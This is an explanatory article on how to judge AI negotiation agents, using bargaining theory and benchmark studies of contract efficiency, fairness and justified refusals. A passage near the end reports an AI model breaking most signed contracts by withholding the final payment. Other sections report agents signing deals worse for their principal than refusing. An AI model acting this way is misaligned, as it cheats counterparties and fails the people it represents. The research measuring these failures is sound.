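# Where conflict avoidance disagrees with Pareto efficiency and fairness in judging AI negotiators

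## What it means to avoid conflict, to be efficient and to be fair

In a negotiation, parties with partly different aims try to agree on an outcome. Buyers and sellers negotiate over prices, unions and employers over wages, and states over territory. AI agents have begun to negotiate for people and companies, and researchers have begun to test how well they do it. The person or organisation an agent negotiates for is its principal.

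Someone testing an AI negotiator could judge it by whether it avoids conflict, reaches an efficient outcome (roughly, one that wastes nothing of value), or reaches a fair one. Researchers have often treated avoiding conflict as part of efficiency, because a negotiation that collapses into a damaging fight leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have signed. But two agents can avoid every fight and still sign deals that waste value or give nearly everything to one side. An agent can even sign a deal that leaves its principal worse off than refusing would have.

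### The bargaining problem

CORE Econ's textbook unit *Cooperation, negotiation, and conflicts of interest* describes two friends who find a $100 note on an empty street. They can share it in many ways, leave it on the ground, or destroy it by fighting over it. Both want to keep the note intact, but they have a conflict of interest over the split, because each extra dollar for one friend is a dollar less for the other. That conflict of interest remains even if they divide the money politely.

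The formal version of the problem goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which models two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. The model consists of a set of available outcomes, each written as a pair of payoffs, and the outcome that results if the two do not cooperate. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that express how strongly each person prefers one outcome, or one gamble over outcomes, to another.

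A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement. A deal's surplus is the parties' total gain over their disagreement payoffs. A deal is individually rational if it gives each party at least its disagreement payoff, and the bargaining range is the set of all such deals.

A numerical example illustrates these terms. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda on preventing disasters between AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It models two countries contesting a territory worth d to each. One of them would win a war with probability p, and war reduces each side's payoff by c, so the expected payoffs from fighting are pd − c for that country and (1 − p)d − c for its opponent. Suppose parties A and B dispute 100 units of some good, A would win a fight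 with probability 0.6, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. A then expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30.

Beside the fight stand four possible deals, with A's payoff written first:

- the equal-gains deal, (60, 40), in which each side gets 10 more than it would from fighting;
- the equal-shares deal, (50, 50);
- the wasteful deal, (53, 37), in which 10 of the 100 units vanish, say on guards and inspectors that neither side needs;
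- the lopsided deal, (95, 5), which gives nearly all the value to A.

A natural way to read the equal-gains deal is as a lottery held in place of a war, an idea Clifton takes from the political scientist Robert Powell. The two countries agree on each side's chance of winning a war and use those odds in the lottery. Here A would win the whole prize with probability 0.6, so the expected payoffs are 60 for A and 40 for B. Each side gets what the war would have given it on average and saves its own 10 units of cost.

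If the parties hand out all 100 units, the bargaining range runs from 50 to 70 units for A. Its width of 20 units equals what the two sides together would lose by fighting. Wasteful deals such as (53, 37) also fall in the range, as long as A gets at least 50 and B at least 30. The lopsided deal is outside the range because it gives B 5 units, while B expects 30 from the fight and would do better to refuse. An agent might still sign for B if it were careless or if its training had rewarded agreement for its own sake.

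### Conflict and a harmless no deal

Disagreement can leave negotiators where they started or make them worse off. In the case Nash treated in 1950, neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In his example, Bill and Jack each own a few household goods and might barter. If they cannot agree, each keeps what he had. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role, and there disagreement may leave them worse off.

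In a no deal, such as Bill and Jack's, the parties part without agreement and keep what they had. Conflict means that the parties spend or destroy value to harm or coerce each other. In the dispute over 100 units, the disagreement outcome is a conflict in which the parties lose 20 units. Bill and Jack lose nothing they had by walking away, but they miss a gain if some trade would have suited both.

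The agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, does not capture this difference. It counts a war and a peaceful refusal both as failures, and every signed deal as a success. If B's agent signed the lopsided deal every time the dispute came up, its agreement rate would be 100 per cent, but its principal would be 25 units worse off per dispute than if they had fought.

### Efficiency and individual rationality

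A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no available alternative would be a Pareto improvement on it. The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-efficient outcomes.

The fight is inefficient because the equal-gains deal gives each side 10 more. Moving from the fight to the wasteful deal is a Pareto improvement, since A gains 3 and B gains 7. But the wasteful deal is also inefficient, because the equal-gains deal would give A another 7 and B another 3. The lopsided deal is efficient, since it hands out all 100 units and B can gain only if A loses. However, moving from the fight to the lopsided deal is not a Pareto improvement, because B drops from 30 to 5.

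An efficient outcome may not be a Pareto improvement on an inefficient one, because efficiency depends on all the available outcomes, while a Pareto improvement is a comparison of only two. Even the equal-shares deal, which few would call unreasonable, is not a Pareto improvement on the wasteful deal, since A would get 50 instead of 53.

Efficiency doesn't guarantee a large total payoff either. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) give the example of a game with two efficient results, (15, 10) and (1, 11), whose payoffs total 25 and 12. The result (1, 11) is efficient only because the second player would lose one unit by moving to (15, 10).

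Efficiency and individual rationality are independent, as Roth (1977) remarks in a footnote to *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*. The lopsided deal is efficient but not individually rational, and the wasteful deal is the reverse. Roth's main result nonetheless connects the two ideas for general rules that pick one outcome for every possible bargaining problem. Nash had required four properties of such a rule. Its choice should not depend on the scale used to measure either party's utility, should not change when options it did not choose are removed, should treat symmetric parties alike, and should be efficient. Roth replaced efficiency with the requirement that both parties gain something and got the same rule.

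Suppose a rule chose the wasteful deal, with gains of 3 for A and 7 for B, although gains of 10 each were available. If we shrink A's utility scale to 30 per cent of its size and B's to 70 per cent, the deal that gave (10, 10) now gives (3, 7), and every point in the shrunken set was already available in the original one. The rule must still choose (3, 7) if unchosen options do not matter, but its choice must shrink to (0.9, 4.9) if scales do not matter. Because it cannot choose both, a rule with these two properties that gives both parties a gain never picks a wasteful deal.

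This theorem applies to consistent rules, and real negotiators need not follow one. They haggle, misread each other and run out of time, so they can end up at (53, 37) without violating any principle they hold.

### Four welfare functions

Judging fairness requires a way to weigh one party's payoff against another's, which judging efficiency does not. A welfare function scores an outcome from the payoffs of all parties. Stastny and colleagues list four that recur in the bargaining literature. In the table, a and b are the two parties' payoffs, a₀ and b₀ are their disagreement payoffs, and a₁ and b₁ are the highest payoffs each could get from any individually rational deal.

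| Welfare function | Score of an outcome |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | a + b |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of a − a₀ and b − b₀ |
| Nash | (a − a₀) × (b − b₀) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the distance between (a − a₀)/(b − b₀) and (a₁ − a₀)/(b₁ − b₀), where a smaller distance is better |

The utilitarian function measures the parties' total gain, however it is divided. The egalitarian function measures the gain of the party that gains least. The Nash function multiplies the parties' gains to give the Nash product. Since a product shrinks quickly when either factor nears zero, the function favours deals that leave both sides a real gain. It makes sense only where neither side loses, because the product of two losses is also positive. The fourth function comes from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975), which showed that a different set of four axioms also leads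 to a unique solution. That solution is the efficient deal at which the parties' gains are in the same proportion as the most each could have hoped to gain.

In the dispute over 100 units, A could get at most 70 and B at most 50, a gain of 20 for each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore gives both equal gains, which results in (60, 40). The egalitarian and Nash functions lead to the same deal. Nash observed that when the parties can pay each other in money, his solution gives both the same profit. The utilitarian function doesn't favor any full division over another, since they all add up to 100.

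Three of the four functions give a usable score to most of the five outcomes:

| Outcome | Payoffs (A, B) | Total | Smaller gain | Nash product | Pareto-efficient | Pareto improvement on the fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | (50, 30) | 80 | 0 | 0 | no | – |
| Equal-gains deal | (60, 40) | 100 | 10 | 100 | yes | yes |
| Equal-shares deal | (50, 50) | 100 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Wasteful deal | (53, 37) | 90 | 3 | 21 | no | yes |
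| Lopsided deal | (95, 5) | 100 | −25 | – | yes | no |

The lopsided deal ties for first on the utilitarian score but comes last on the egalitarian score. It ranks below the fight there because B keeps its 30 units in a fight but loses 25 of them in the deal. On these numbers, an observer who cares about the worse-off party would prefer the fight.

That ranking arises when someone, such as a tester, uses the egalitarian function to score what negotiators have actually done. As a rule for choosing, the function listed by Stastny and colleagues considers only efficient outcomes, so it would never recommend the fight. The best outcome also depends on whether the score counts gains or raw payoffs. With raw payoffs, the fight still beats the lopsided deal, 30 to 5, but the equal-shares deal comes out best because the poorer party gets 50. Counting gains means accepting that A's better odds in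 a war entitle it to a larger share of the peace, and fair-minded people, or agents they have trained, may disagree about that.

The four functions can diverge more than the example with 100 units suggests, as Nash's barter problem shows. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each good has a stated utility for each man. The Nash product is highest when Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. A utilitarian would have Bill keep the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. The gains become 14 and 4, and the total rises from 17 to 18. An egalitarian would change the Nash trade by letting Jack keep his knife with a probability of seven in eight, so that each man expects to gain 6.75. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, if it too may use a lottery, gives Bill a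 gain of about 11.2 and Jack about 5.3. All four arrangements are efficient, and both men prefer any of them to not trading.

The rules diverge partly because some of them depend on the units in which utility is measured. If all of Jack's utilities are multiplied by a hundred, his preferences stay the same, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules select the same trades as before. The utilitarian rule, however, now gives Jack every item, including Bill's. Utilitarian and egalitarian scores assume that one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules avoid this assumption but have other drawbacks. Under the Nash rule, a party can end up worse off when the set of available payoffs grows, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can change when an unchosen option is removed.

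### Why the standards seemed to coincide

Much of the early work on cooperation between AI agents used games in which a single outcome meets all three standards. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Clifton gives, two players who both cooperate get −1 each, two who both defect get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. Mutual cooperation avoids conflict, is efficient, has the highest total and treats the players equally, and both players prefer it to mutual defection. A researcher who trains agents on this game therefore doesn't have to decide which of these properties is the goal. Stastny and colleagues made a related criticism in 2021, that the environments typically studied have a single cooperative outcome on which all agents can agree.

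The definitions of the period fit such games well. Clifton's agenda uses "cooperation failures" for a broad class of potentially catastrophic inefficiencies, including destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. The worry was about war and extortion, where the conflict is the inefficiency. (Rational parties may still fight, for instance because neither can trust the other to honour a settlement.) But the agenda also contains a narrower idea, the "peaceful bargaining strategy", which must avoid destructive conflict and be preferable, for rational agents, to a strategy that leads to it. Strategies that end in the wasteful deal meet both conditions.

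*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out cooperation as a field of AI research, describes cooperation as agents seeking ways to jointly improve their welfare. It defines a cooperative opportunity as a situation in which agents might achieve joint gains or avoid joint losses. "Joint" could mean either that each party gains or that the total rises. The lopsided deal of (95, 5) fails the first test because B loses 25, but it passes the second because the total rises from 80 to 100. The paper distinguishes the perspective of an individual pursuing their own goals from that of a planner pursuing some notion of social welfare. An agent loyal to B would refuse the deal, while a planner who adds up payoffs would not object to it.

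*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest recent example of merging conflict avoidance with Pareto efficiency. It defines "conflict" as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. This broad definition is useful because it lets one theory cover wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a shared resource, all of which leave the parties with less than they could have had. But it also counts the wasteful deal as a conflict, though nobody harmed anybody, and does the same if Bill and Jack fail to find a trade that would have pleased both. It does not apply to the lopsided deal.

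*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton's essay on artificial general intelligence, takes much the same approach. It defines costly conflict as an outcome for which there is another that all the agents involved prefer. Clifton admits in a footnote that this definition does not single out particularly bad conflicts or separate them from cases where agents were inefficient but still avoided catastrophe. That distinction matters a great deal to anyone whose main fear is catastrophe.

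### Which implications hold

An efficient outcome involves no conflict if two conditions hold. The first is that a peaceful deal is available which gives each side what it would expect from the fight and shares out the saved costs. In the dispute over 100 units, any division that gives A between 50 and 70 meets this condition. If nobody can enforce such a deal, it may not really be available, and the fight may then be the best outcome the parties can reach. The second condition is that neither party prefers the fight to every settlement the other would accept. Clifton mentions the extreme case of pure spite, in which an agent acts as though its aim were to minimise another's payoff. Such an agent may prefer a destructive fight to any settlement its opponent would accept, and the fight is then efficient given the parties' own preferences.

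Peace does not imply efficiency, even without unusual conditions, since the wasteful deal is peaceful but inefficient. Peace does not imply individual rationality either, since the lopsided deal is peaceful but not individually rational for B.

Whether fairness agrees with the other criteria depends on whether one looks at the top of a ranking or the rest of it. The best outcome under each of the four welfare functions is efficient, or at least one is when several tie. Under the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions, the best outcome is also individually rational whenever the bargaining range offers both sides a gain. The utilitarian function does not guarantee this, because it does not include disagreement payoffs.

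Lower down the ranking, a Pareto improvement always raises the utilitarian score and never reduces the egalitarian one. But either score can also rise without a Pareto improvement. Moving from the fight to the lopsided deal adds 20 units to the total but leaves B worse off. Moving from the equal-shares deal to the wasteful deal destroys 10 units, yet it raises the egalitarian score because the smaller gain goes from 0 to 3.

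## Retail and rental contracts that both sides could have improved

In the dispute over 100 units, 10 of them were wasted on guards and inspectors under the inefficient deal. Waste in everyday commerce is harder to spot because it comes from leaving out a term that would have helped both sides, and both may still be satisfied with the deal.

AgenticPay is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that measures this kind of waste. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) set AI agents 160 tasks in online retail, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. The goods come from real listings and range from restaurant food at $2 to apartments at $12,400 a month. Each contract has a price and several other terms, such as delivery and returns for a product or lease length for an apartment. Forty tasks have one buyer and one seller, and the other 120 have several buyers, several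 sellers or both.

Each agent knows its own price limit and how much it values each term, but not the other side's limit or values, and it is instructed to keep its own preferences confidential. In each of up to 20 rounds, the agents exchange messages and complete proposed contracts, and they have a deal once both propose the same contract. Before each message, an agent writes private notes guessing the other side's price limit and planning its next move.

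In AgenticPay, an agent that reaches no agreement gains and loses nothing, so a breakdown counts as a harmless no deal. Every agent therefore avoids conflict in all 160 tasks, and a tester who looked only for conflict could not tell a good negotiator from a bad one.

### How a contract term can create value

Liu and colleagues measure each side's gain in money:

- buyer's gain = V − p + b₁ + b₂ + …
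- seller's gain = p − C + s₁ + s₂ + …

Here p is the price, V is what the basic good is worth to the buyer, and C is what it costs the seller. The buyer values the agreed version of the first term at b₁, and the seller values it at s₁, which is negative if the term costs the seller money. Adding the two lines gives the total gain:

- total = V − C + (b₁ + s₁) + (b₂ + s₂) + …

The price does not affect the total surplus, because each extra dollar the buyer pays goes to the seller. Changing another term can raise the total, even if one side dislikes the change, as long as one side gains more than the other loses. The total is largest when each term is set to the option with the highest combined value. For a term such as the length of a lease, each extra month adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so the best choice is always the longest or the shortest lease allowed.

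Suppose a buyer values a good at 1,000 and it costs the seller 800. Express delivery is worth 70 to the buyer and costs the seller 30, so including it raises their combined gain from 200 to 240, the largest possible. The table shows three possible contracts. Its last column gives the Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains after dividing each by 240, so its maximum is 0.25.

| Contract | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total | Share of largest total | Product of the two shares |
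|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 900, standard delivery | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Price 950, express delivery | 120 | 120 | 240 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Price 1,050, express delivery | 20 | 220 | 240 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Both sides could have improved on the first contract, even though it looks like a model compromise. Its price is exactly halfway between cost and value, and each side gains 100. Adding express delivery and raising the price to 950 would give each side another 20. With express delivery, any price from 930 to 970 would leave both sides at least as well off as they are under the first contract.

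The third contract is also efficient, since it includes every term worth including, but the seller gets nearly all the gain. Moving from the first contract to the third is not a Pareto improvement, because the buyer's gain falls from 100 to 20. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions all rank the second contract highest, while the utilitarian function ranks the second and third equally.

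Negotiation researchers call raising the total value of a deal "creating value" and winning a larger share of it "claiming value". *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on business-school exercises, measures the first by the parties' combined surplus and the second by each party's share of it. When one buyer and one seller can adjust the price freely, they can always divide newly created value so that both benefit. Any deal that falls short of the largest possible combined surplus could therefore have been better for both.

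### What the agents signed

Liu and colleagues tested five models, each playing both buyer and seller. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are commercial models, while Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3-38B are free to download. Between 0.6 and 8.2 per cent of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model. Negotiations took an average of 3.2 to 6.6 of the 20 permitted rounds.

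The contracts were poor, with an average total ranging from 0.57 of the maximum for InternVL3 to 0.67 for Gemini, so the agents left a third or more of the value unclaimed. The buyer and seller who forgot about express delivery did better, reaching 0.83.

In tasks with several buyers or sellers, some of this loss could come from choosing the wrong partner. The maximum there is what the best possible pair could achieve, so even a perfect contract with the second-best seller would fall short. But this can't be the main explanation, at least for Gemini. With failed negotiations counted as zero, its average total was 0.58 in tasks with one buyer and one seller, where there was no choice of partner, and 0.52 in the larger markets.

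The next table gives results for all five models. Gains are shares of the largest possible total, and a negotiation counts as zero if it failed or if either side lost money.

| Model | Timeouts | Average rounds | Average total gain | Average gain of the side that gained less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 5.7 | 0.54 | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 4.5 | 0.41 | 0.119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 6.6 | 0.43 | 0.126 |
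| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 3.2 | 0.35 | 0.083 |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 3.2 | 0.29 | 0.085 |

These totals are much lower than the averages for signed contracts. Timeouts are too rare to explain the difference, so many contracts presumably left one side worse off than refusing would have.

The table also shows why the agreement rate is a poor guide to efficiency. Claude ran out of time more often than Qwen but produced a larger average total, even with its failures counted as zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, similarly found that when models bargained over price alone, the leading ones closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much surplus they won.

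An earlier competition helps explain how agents can get better at reaching deals without getting better at creating value within them. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents instructed by people from more than 50 countries. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. In negotiations over several issues, agents with warm, friendly instructions created more value on average because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no significant effect on the value created, and warm agents earned less for themselves.

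### Efficient contracts with uneven gains

Liu and colleagues also measured how often a contract was both efficient and fair. They counted a contract as efficient if it lay within 0.05 of the Pareto frontier, and as fair if the product of the two sides' shares was at least 0.20. No model met both conditions in more than 8.9 per cent of its agreements.

Claude reached the frontier most often, in 21.2 per cent of its agreements, against 14.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. But only about 40 per cent of Claude's efficient contracts passed the fairness test, compared with 56 per cent of GPT-5.4's. The proportion of agreements that were both efficient and fair was therefore almost the same, at 8.5 per cent for Claude and 8.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

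Overall, though, Claude's agents divided the gains about as evenly as the other model's. In the table above, the side that gained less received about 29 per cent of the total gain for both models. It also received 29 per cent for InternVL3, which created the least value, and 27 per cent for Gemini, which created the most. How much value a model created was therefore a poor guide to how evenly its agents divided it.

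An agent that accepts a price of 900 with standard delivery avoids a breakdown. Adding express delivery puts the contract on the Pareto frontier, but the buyer still gets only 20 of the 240 units of gain. All three contracts in the example are agreements, so reporting only that the agents "reached agreement" doesn't distinguish between them.

The researchers chose the fairness threshold of 0.20 themselves, and the 8.9 per cent figure depends on it. For a fully efficient contract, the threshold allows splits as uneven as about 72 to 28. In the example, any price from 897 to 1,003 with express delivery would pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.16 would allow splits as uneven as 80 to 20.

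The threshold also mixes fairness with efficiency. The contract at 900 with standard delivery splits its gains equally, but it fails the fairness test because it is inefficient, with a product of only 0.17. An equal split passes only if the total is at least 0.89 of the maximum. To measure fairness alone, a tester would have to look at how the parties divided the gain they achieved.

### How demanding the yardstick is

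Someone who knew both sides' preferences could find the largest possible total, but each agent knows only its own and has reason to be careful about revealing them. If the buyer reveals that express delivery is worth 70, the seller can try to charge nearly 70 for a service that costs 30. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, note that such incentives generally keep rational negotiators with private information from reaching fully efficient agreements. Some of the loss in AgenticPay may therefore result from reasonable caution.

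An experiment in *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that caution isn't the main problem. The researchers had agents from two families of models negotiate job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five options each, for 3,125 possible packages, and each side had its own table of points. On one issue, both sides wanted the same option and only had to notice that they agreed. The researchers told some pairs to describe their priorities truthfully and allowed others to misrepresent them.

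The agents agreed in 96.2 per cent of 160 negotiations, but on average they lost 20.5 per cent of the available joint value. The truthful pairs lost 19.5 per cent and the others 21.6 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In 76.6 per cent of deals, the agents did not choose the best option on the issue where their interests matched. A package drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on that issue.

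Only 0.7 per cent of the deals lay exactly on the Pareto frontier. This is less bad than it sounds, because Li and colleagues allowed no margin for near misses, and a random acceptable package would have been on the frontier only 1.1 per cent of the time. Lost value is a better measure, and the agents lost slightly less than the 24.1 per cent that a random acceptable package would have lost.

Li and colleagues then looked for the cause by giving one model the transcripts and asking what a negotiator wanted most. They changed only the model's own table of points. The model answered correctly 66.6 per cent of the time when its priorities matched the negotiator's, but only 51.6 per cent of the time when they were reversed, so it must have been attributing its own preferences to the negotiator. An agent that does this is likely to overlook trades like the one over express delivery, which depend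 on the two sides valuing a term differently.

AgenticPay's preferences are also artificial. Liu and colleagues took the goods from real listings but generated the values agents placed on each term. A real tenant might care much more about a sixth month than a twelfth, but the benchmark values every month equally. When the researchers rescored the signed contracts with diminishing returns, the results remained far below the maximum, though Claude moved slightly ahead of Gemini on the Nash product. This check is limited because the agents had negotiated to satisfy different preferences.

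Because the same model is on both sides, a strong model can't exploit a weak one, but the results also can't show how a model would fare against a different one.

### Better results in other negotiations

Other experiments have produced much more efficient deals. In a job negotiation from PieArena, 23 pairs of business students achieved an average of 0.874 of the largest possible combined surplus. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 0.960, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 0.800, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 0.754. GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.4, which did so poorly in AgenticPay, so weak models can't be the only reason for the low totals there. However, Zhu and colleagues used the same job negotiation to screen out models that couldn't complete it properly, which probably raised the overall results.

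Help with planning made a large difference to some of these models. When Zhu and colleagues added software that tracked the negotiation and set goals for each round, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.800 to 0.903, while GPT-5 rose less, to 0.970. In AgenticPay, a stronger planning method raised Qwen's score only from 24.5 to 25.9 out of 100 on a sample of 32 tasks.

Agents do especially well when they can calculate what a contract is worth. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied contracts in which a buyer and a seller settle a quantity and a payment. The quantity determines how much value they create, and the payment splits that value between them. The agents' instructions gave the payoff formulas, though only the buyer knew what demand to expect. Across 9,840 negotiations between nine models, the agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the largest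 possible surplus, before any deduction for delay.

The division of that surplus varied much more. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer received on average 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When models from different companies negotiated, switching which company's model was the seller moved the division by 7 to 18 percentage points, an effect AgenticPay could not show. The buyers' advantage with Qwen may not carry over to other settings, since sellers scored higher on average with a different Qwen model in AgenticPay.

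In August 2026, Sajja and colleagues tested the newer models Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents negotiated 11-week catering contracts covering prices, deliveries and payments. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. When the caterer's costs and supplies were predictable, the contracts came close to the Pareto frontier and some reached it. When costs and supplies were highly unpredictable, the results were much worse. In one such setting, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

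One reason was that the agents left out contingency clauses, which set out what happens if something goes wrong. A clause might let the caterer replace a missing dish with one of equal value, or make up a failed delivery the following week. Like express delivery, such a clause can be worth more to one side than it costs the other. A simple program that began with ambitious demands and lowered them as the deadline approached did better than the models. The models included contingency clauses when Sajja and colleagues told them to, but this did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

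Parties that sign an efficient contract may still not receive its value. AgenticPay scores a contract as if both sides will carry it out. Sajja and colleagues gave their agents a separate set of ready-made contracts to carry out. When GPT-5.6 Sol played a customer whose supplier kept its promises, it broke the contract in 90 per cent of cases, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. Instructing agents not to be the first to break a contract greatly reduced such behaviour across the models.

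### Improving a deal after it is signed

People overlook valuable terms too, partly because revealing what they want can weaken their position on price. In 1985 the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed the "post-settlement settlement" to address this. The parties first make a deal as usual. A neutral third party then questions each in private and suggests a new version, which replaces the first only if both accept it. A buyer who urgently needs the goods would hide that urgency while negotiating the price, but revealing it is much safer once there is a deal to fall back on.

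Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tried this with an AI model as the third party and people negotiating the sale of a web domain. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements had anything in the field for terms other than price. The AI added such terms to all 75, including the timing of payment and help with the transfer, and left the price unchanged in 73. Both sides accepted the new version in 65 cases (87 per cent).

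Because the price stayed fixed, the intermediary could add only terms that suited both sides or at least compensated each for what it gave up. In the delivery example, adding express service at the old price of 900 would cut the seller's gain from 100 to 70, and the seller would refuse. In the interviews, the sellers and buyers most often brought up public recognition or promotion, which they had largely left out when bargaining over price.

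Participants whose deals went through this second stage rated the fairness of the final agreement at 5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.84 among those who kept their first deal. Yang and Nyarko caution that some of the improvement in ratings may come from the attention participants received or from hearing the offer presented as good for both sides. They also didn't calculate what the new terms were worth. But each side could have kept its signed deal without penalty, so its acceptance is reasonable evidence that it preferred the new one.

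## Price negotiations in which no deal can be the right outcome

Improving a contract helps only if some contract is worth signing, and in some negotiations none is. Suppose a buyer will pay at most 90 for a good and the seller will accept no less than 100. At a price of 95, each side loses 5. At any price p, the buyer gains 90 − p and the seller gains p − 100. These gains add up to −10, so every deal harms at least one of them.

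Ending without a deal is Pareto-efficient here, because no price would make one party better off without making the other worse off. It also involves no conflict, since both keep what they had. Yet it counts as a failure in the agreement rate. An agent trained to raise that rate would learn to sign at 95, or at almost any other price, because it is rewarded only for signing.

The buyer will pay at most 90 and the seller will accept no less than 100, but neither knows the other's limit, so neither can tell that the negotiation is hopeless. Each also has a reason to pretend that its limit is stricter than it is. If the buyer would instead pay up to 100 and the seller would accept 90, a deal could benefit both, but they may still walk away from it if both pretend their limits are stricter.

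### How hidden limits block worthwhile trades

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no negotiating procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one good, under these conditions:

- Each party knows its own limit. About the other's limit it knows only the range of possible values and how likely they are, and its own limit gives it no further clue.
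- The two ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- Each party wants the largest expected gain in money and will misstate its limit if that pays.
- Each party can refuse to take part, and does so if it expects to lose.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no subsidy from outside.

Under these conditions, no procedure makes the parties trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, and only then. The result covers sealed bids, long haggling and mediators who hear each side in private.

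Suppose a mediator asks a buyer and a seller for their limits, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer has no reason to lie if its answer affects only whether it trades, not what it pays. The mediator can arrange this by charging the buyer the seller's limit, which is the lowest limit the buyer could have stated and still traded. For the same reason, the seller should receive the buyer's limit. If the buyer's limit is 70 and the seller's is 50, the buyer pays 50 and the seller receives 70. Each gains 20, but the trade creates only 20 in total, so the mediator has to supply the other 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other scheme removes the shortfall.

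Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades fail. Suppose every limit from 0 to 100 is equally likely and the parties hand in sealed prices. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade halfway between the two. If the buyer's limit is 70 and the seller's is 50, honest parties would trade at 60 and gain 10 each. But against an honest seller, the buyer could bid 60, trade at 55 and gain 15. The seller has the same incentive to ask for more than 50.

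If both reason like this, they can reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better on average by changing its own strategy. In the equilibrium economists usually study for this game, the buyer bids two-thirds of its limit plus 8.3, and the seller asks for two-thirds of its limit plus 25. A buyer with a limit of 70 bids 55 and a seller with a limit of 50 asks for 58.3. Because the bid is below the asking price, they lose a trade worth 20.

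In this equilibrium, the parties trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25. They miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but because these are the least valuable ones, the parties lose only about 16 per cent of the possible surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure would preserve more of the surplus on average in this example.

A tester who can see both parties' limits would count the lost trade as a failure, though neither party could have bid better with what it knew. Some negotiations therefore fail because of private information, not because of a defect in the agent. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, cite the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest AI agents left some gains unrealised.

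But the theorem cannot justify a deal that an agent should have known would lose money, because either party can always refuse. It also assumes that the parties lie when lying benefits them, so two agents that reliably told each other the truth could do better. People also turn down profitable deals because the offers seem unfair, not only because of secrecy. Secrecy can do more harm between states, where the alternative to a deal may be war.

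### Testing refusals separately from agreements

TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for bargaining over price alone, tests whether agents can tell the two situations apart. Each of 13 models takes part in 1,800 negotiations, called episodes. In 1,200 of them, the buyer's limit is above the seller's, so a deal is possible. In the other 600, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, as in the example of 90 and 100.

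The tested model plays the buyer in half the episodes and the seller in the rest. Its opponent is a computer program with a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance that ranges from conciliatory to aggressive. Fixed rules determine the program's prices, and a language model only puts the program's decisions into words. Every tested model therefore faces the same opponent, so Zhang and colleagues can trace a bad result to the tested model.

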